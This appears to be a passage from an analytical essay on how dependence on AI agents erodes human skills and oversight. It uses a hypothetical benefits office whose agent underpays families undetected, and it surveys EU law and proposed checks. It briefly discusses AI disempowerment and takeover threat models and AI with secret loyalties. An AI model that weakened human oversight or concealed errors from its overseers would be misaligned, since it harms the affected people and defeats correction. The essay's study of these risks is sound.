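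*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 real job tasks. Loss of skills and oversight made up 21.3% of the scenarios, mostly in cases where the agent assisted a worker instead of replacing one. Workers who read some of the scenarios for their own jobs rated their plausibility at 4.03 out of 5. The study shows that workers find the risk believable, but it does not measure how often the risk occurs.

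An organization slows down when its experienced staff leave, and *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that it also loses the ability to diagnose new kinds of failure and to train the next generation. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss to begin before agents take over the work. People have little reason to spend years learning a job they expect AI to do soon, and employers have little reason to train them.

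But persistent agents can preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when staff leave, such as the clerk's freight limit. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) points out that new engineers and AI agents lack the same knowledge about how a company works, and it treats skills as portable packages of that knowledge. If the packages are written in plain language, new employees could read them too.

*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) formalizes the difference. People can't take a role back from an opaque tool because rebuilding the knowledge stored in it would take too much work. The paper's everyday example is navigation, where relying on GPS weakens spatial memory, while a map leaves the user something to learn from. An agent that keeps its lessons in readable notes is more like the map, and one that keeps them in an adapter is more like GPS.

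### A payments office after three years

In a hypothetical example, a city office pays housing benefit to 6,000 households a month. Working out one payment by hand takes 15 minutes, so a month's payments take 1,500 hours, the work of ten full-time clerks at 150 hours each. In 2026 the office gives the work to an agent and the clerks leave. By 2029 the three supervisors who remain approve the payments but have never calculated one.

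The supervisors would have four and a half minutes for each payment even if they did nothing else. The agent has 1,400 notes on questions the 2026 manual doesn't cover, such as how to count a seasonal worker's income. The law has also changed twice since the manual's last update.

In March 2029 a charity discovers that the agent has been underpaying families with a disabled child. The director wants to stop the agent while she investigates, and for a short time she can, by sending every household the same amount as last month. If 8% of households have a change in circumstances each month, 480 payments will be wrong in the first month and about 1,300 in the third.

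Taking the work back permanently is much harder. Suppose an office wants to replace an agent that costs €5,000 a month with ten new clerks who cost €4,500 each. The clerks need six months of training, and the office has to run the agent in the meantime, so the changeover costs €300,000. After that, the office pays €40,000 a month more than before. It also has nobody to teach the clerks, who may make more mistakes than the agent in their first year.

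The director will probably keep the agent and ask the vendor to correct it. She can legally switch it off at any time, but she can't keep it off for more than a few weeks. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes the same split using the distinction in economics between formal and real authority. Managers can keep formal authority, such as the final signature, while real authority moves to whoever controls the information and proposes the options.

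How long relearning takes depends on how much skill is left. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this with a person's capability H, from 0 to 1. When people do all the work themselves, capability grows at the rate:

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)

Here α is the speed of learning, and 0.01 represents what someone with no skill can still learn through training. Under this equation, skill takes about 2.2/α to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and about 6.7/α to rise from 0 to 0.9, so an office that has kept half its skill recovers about three times as fast as one that has lost all of it.

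In the full model, people delegate more when the AI's capability K is higher than their own. Starting from full skill and no delegation, a small amount of delegation grows or shrinks at the rate γ(K − 1), where γ is how strongly people respond to the difference. It dies out if the AI is worse than a fully skilled person (K below 1) and spreads if the AI is better. The model's parameters don't come from real offices, and it leaves out people who deliberately keep practicing.

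The fourth premise is therefore believable for a single office, but it depends on choices about who controls the agent's notes and what form they are in. The new clerks can learn from 1,400 worked exceptions if the notes are readable and the city owns them, but they have to start from the 2026 manual if the vendor holds the notes in a form that only its own model can use.

### From one office to a whole society

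The fifth premise requires much more than many dependent offices. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence over important decisions and every realistic way to restore it. The payments office is dependent, but its city isn't permanently disempowered under this definition, because the council can still vote for the €300,000.

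Davidson argues that people can respond to these problems as they appear, since a gradual process leaves time to understand it and AI could help find solutions. He thinks a few people gaining extreme power, or AI with harmful aims causing a catastrophe, is about ten times more likely than all humans losing power to AI that does what people want. He adds that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be very good, because people often decide badly.

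The housing benefit example partly supports him. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the old clerks, families are better off, and returning to manual work just to keep people in charge would harm them. But his reply assumes that people can still tell whether the AI is trustworthy. In this office, a charity found the error, and the three supervisors couldn't have found it by checking the calculation themselves.

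Waiting for problems to appear also works better for some losses than for others. A city can change its budget in a year, but replacing experienced staff takes longer once nobody is left to train them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time, so they couldn't easily use one to correct the others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an intermediate stage, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone even though the teams' output reflects human values less well. None of these works shows that such losses would be permanent, and the fifth premise remains the most speculative.

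### Checks and the law

Most checks on dependence are cheap if they start before staff lose their skills. Working out one payment in twenty by hand would have taken the payments office 75 hours a month, or half a clerk's time, and cost about €2,250 a month. The office would have had someone who could spot the underpayments and train others. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures, including rotating staff, preserving their skills and teaching them to recognize fatigue.

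Four checks would address much of what went wrong in the two examples. European Union law already contains parts of each:

| Check | What it would mean in practice | Closest EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback drills | Staff regularly do a share of the work without the agent | Most financial firms must test their plans for computer failures at least once a year |
| Portability duties | The vendor hands over notes, skills and logs in a usable form | The Data Act gives cloud customers the right to switch providers and take their data |
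| Separation of approvers | Whoever configures the agent can't also approve its actions | Rules for the EU's own budget separate the official who authorizes spending from the one who pays |
| Public audit | Outsiders test the agent on old cases and publish the results | Public auditors examine government spending, and the AI Act requires public authorities to register many high-risk AI systems |

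None of these laws fully covers dependence on an agent. A financial firm can pass its yearly test by switching to a second computer system, without anyone doing the work by hand. The Data Act covers data generated by a customer's use of a service, which probably includes an agent's notes. But it excludes the provider's trade secrets, and the provider could claim that an adapter is one. Rules on separate approvers were written for people, and two officials who both rely on the same agent's summary provide little more protection than one.

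The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty, requiring effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to override them and disregard their output. The high-risk list includes systems that decide on public benefits, so it would cover the payments office, but it generally doesn't cover an agent that books a private company's invoices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Act doesn't require an office to keep enough skilled staff to do the work if it stops the system.

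To guard against concentrated power, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and share strong capabilities among several parties. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that emergency AI systems shut down automatically on a fixed date, that independent boards be able to revoke a state's authorization to use a system, and that governments report publicly on how they use AI. An end date would have helped against the interior minister, because someone would have had to publicly renew the agents' authority over permits.

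All these checks mean giving up some work, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more valuable that work is, the stronger the incentive to get around the rules. They see limits on AI's influence mainly as a way to gain time. A drill that takes half of one clerk's time may survive a budget round, but a rule requiring the office to rehire all ten clerks probably wouldn't.
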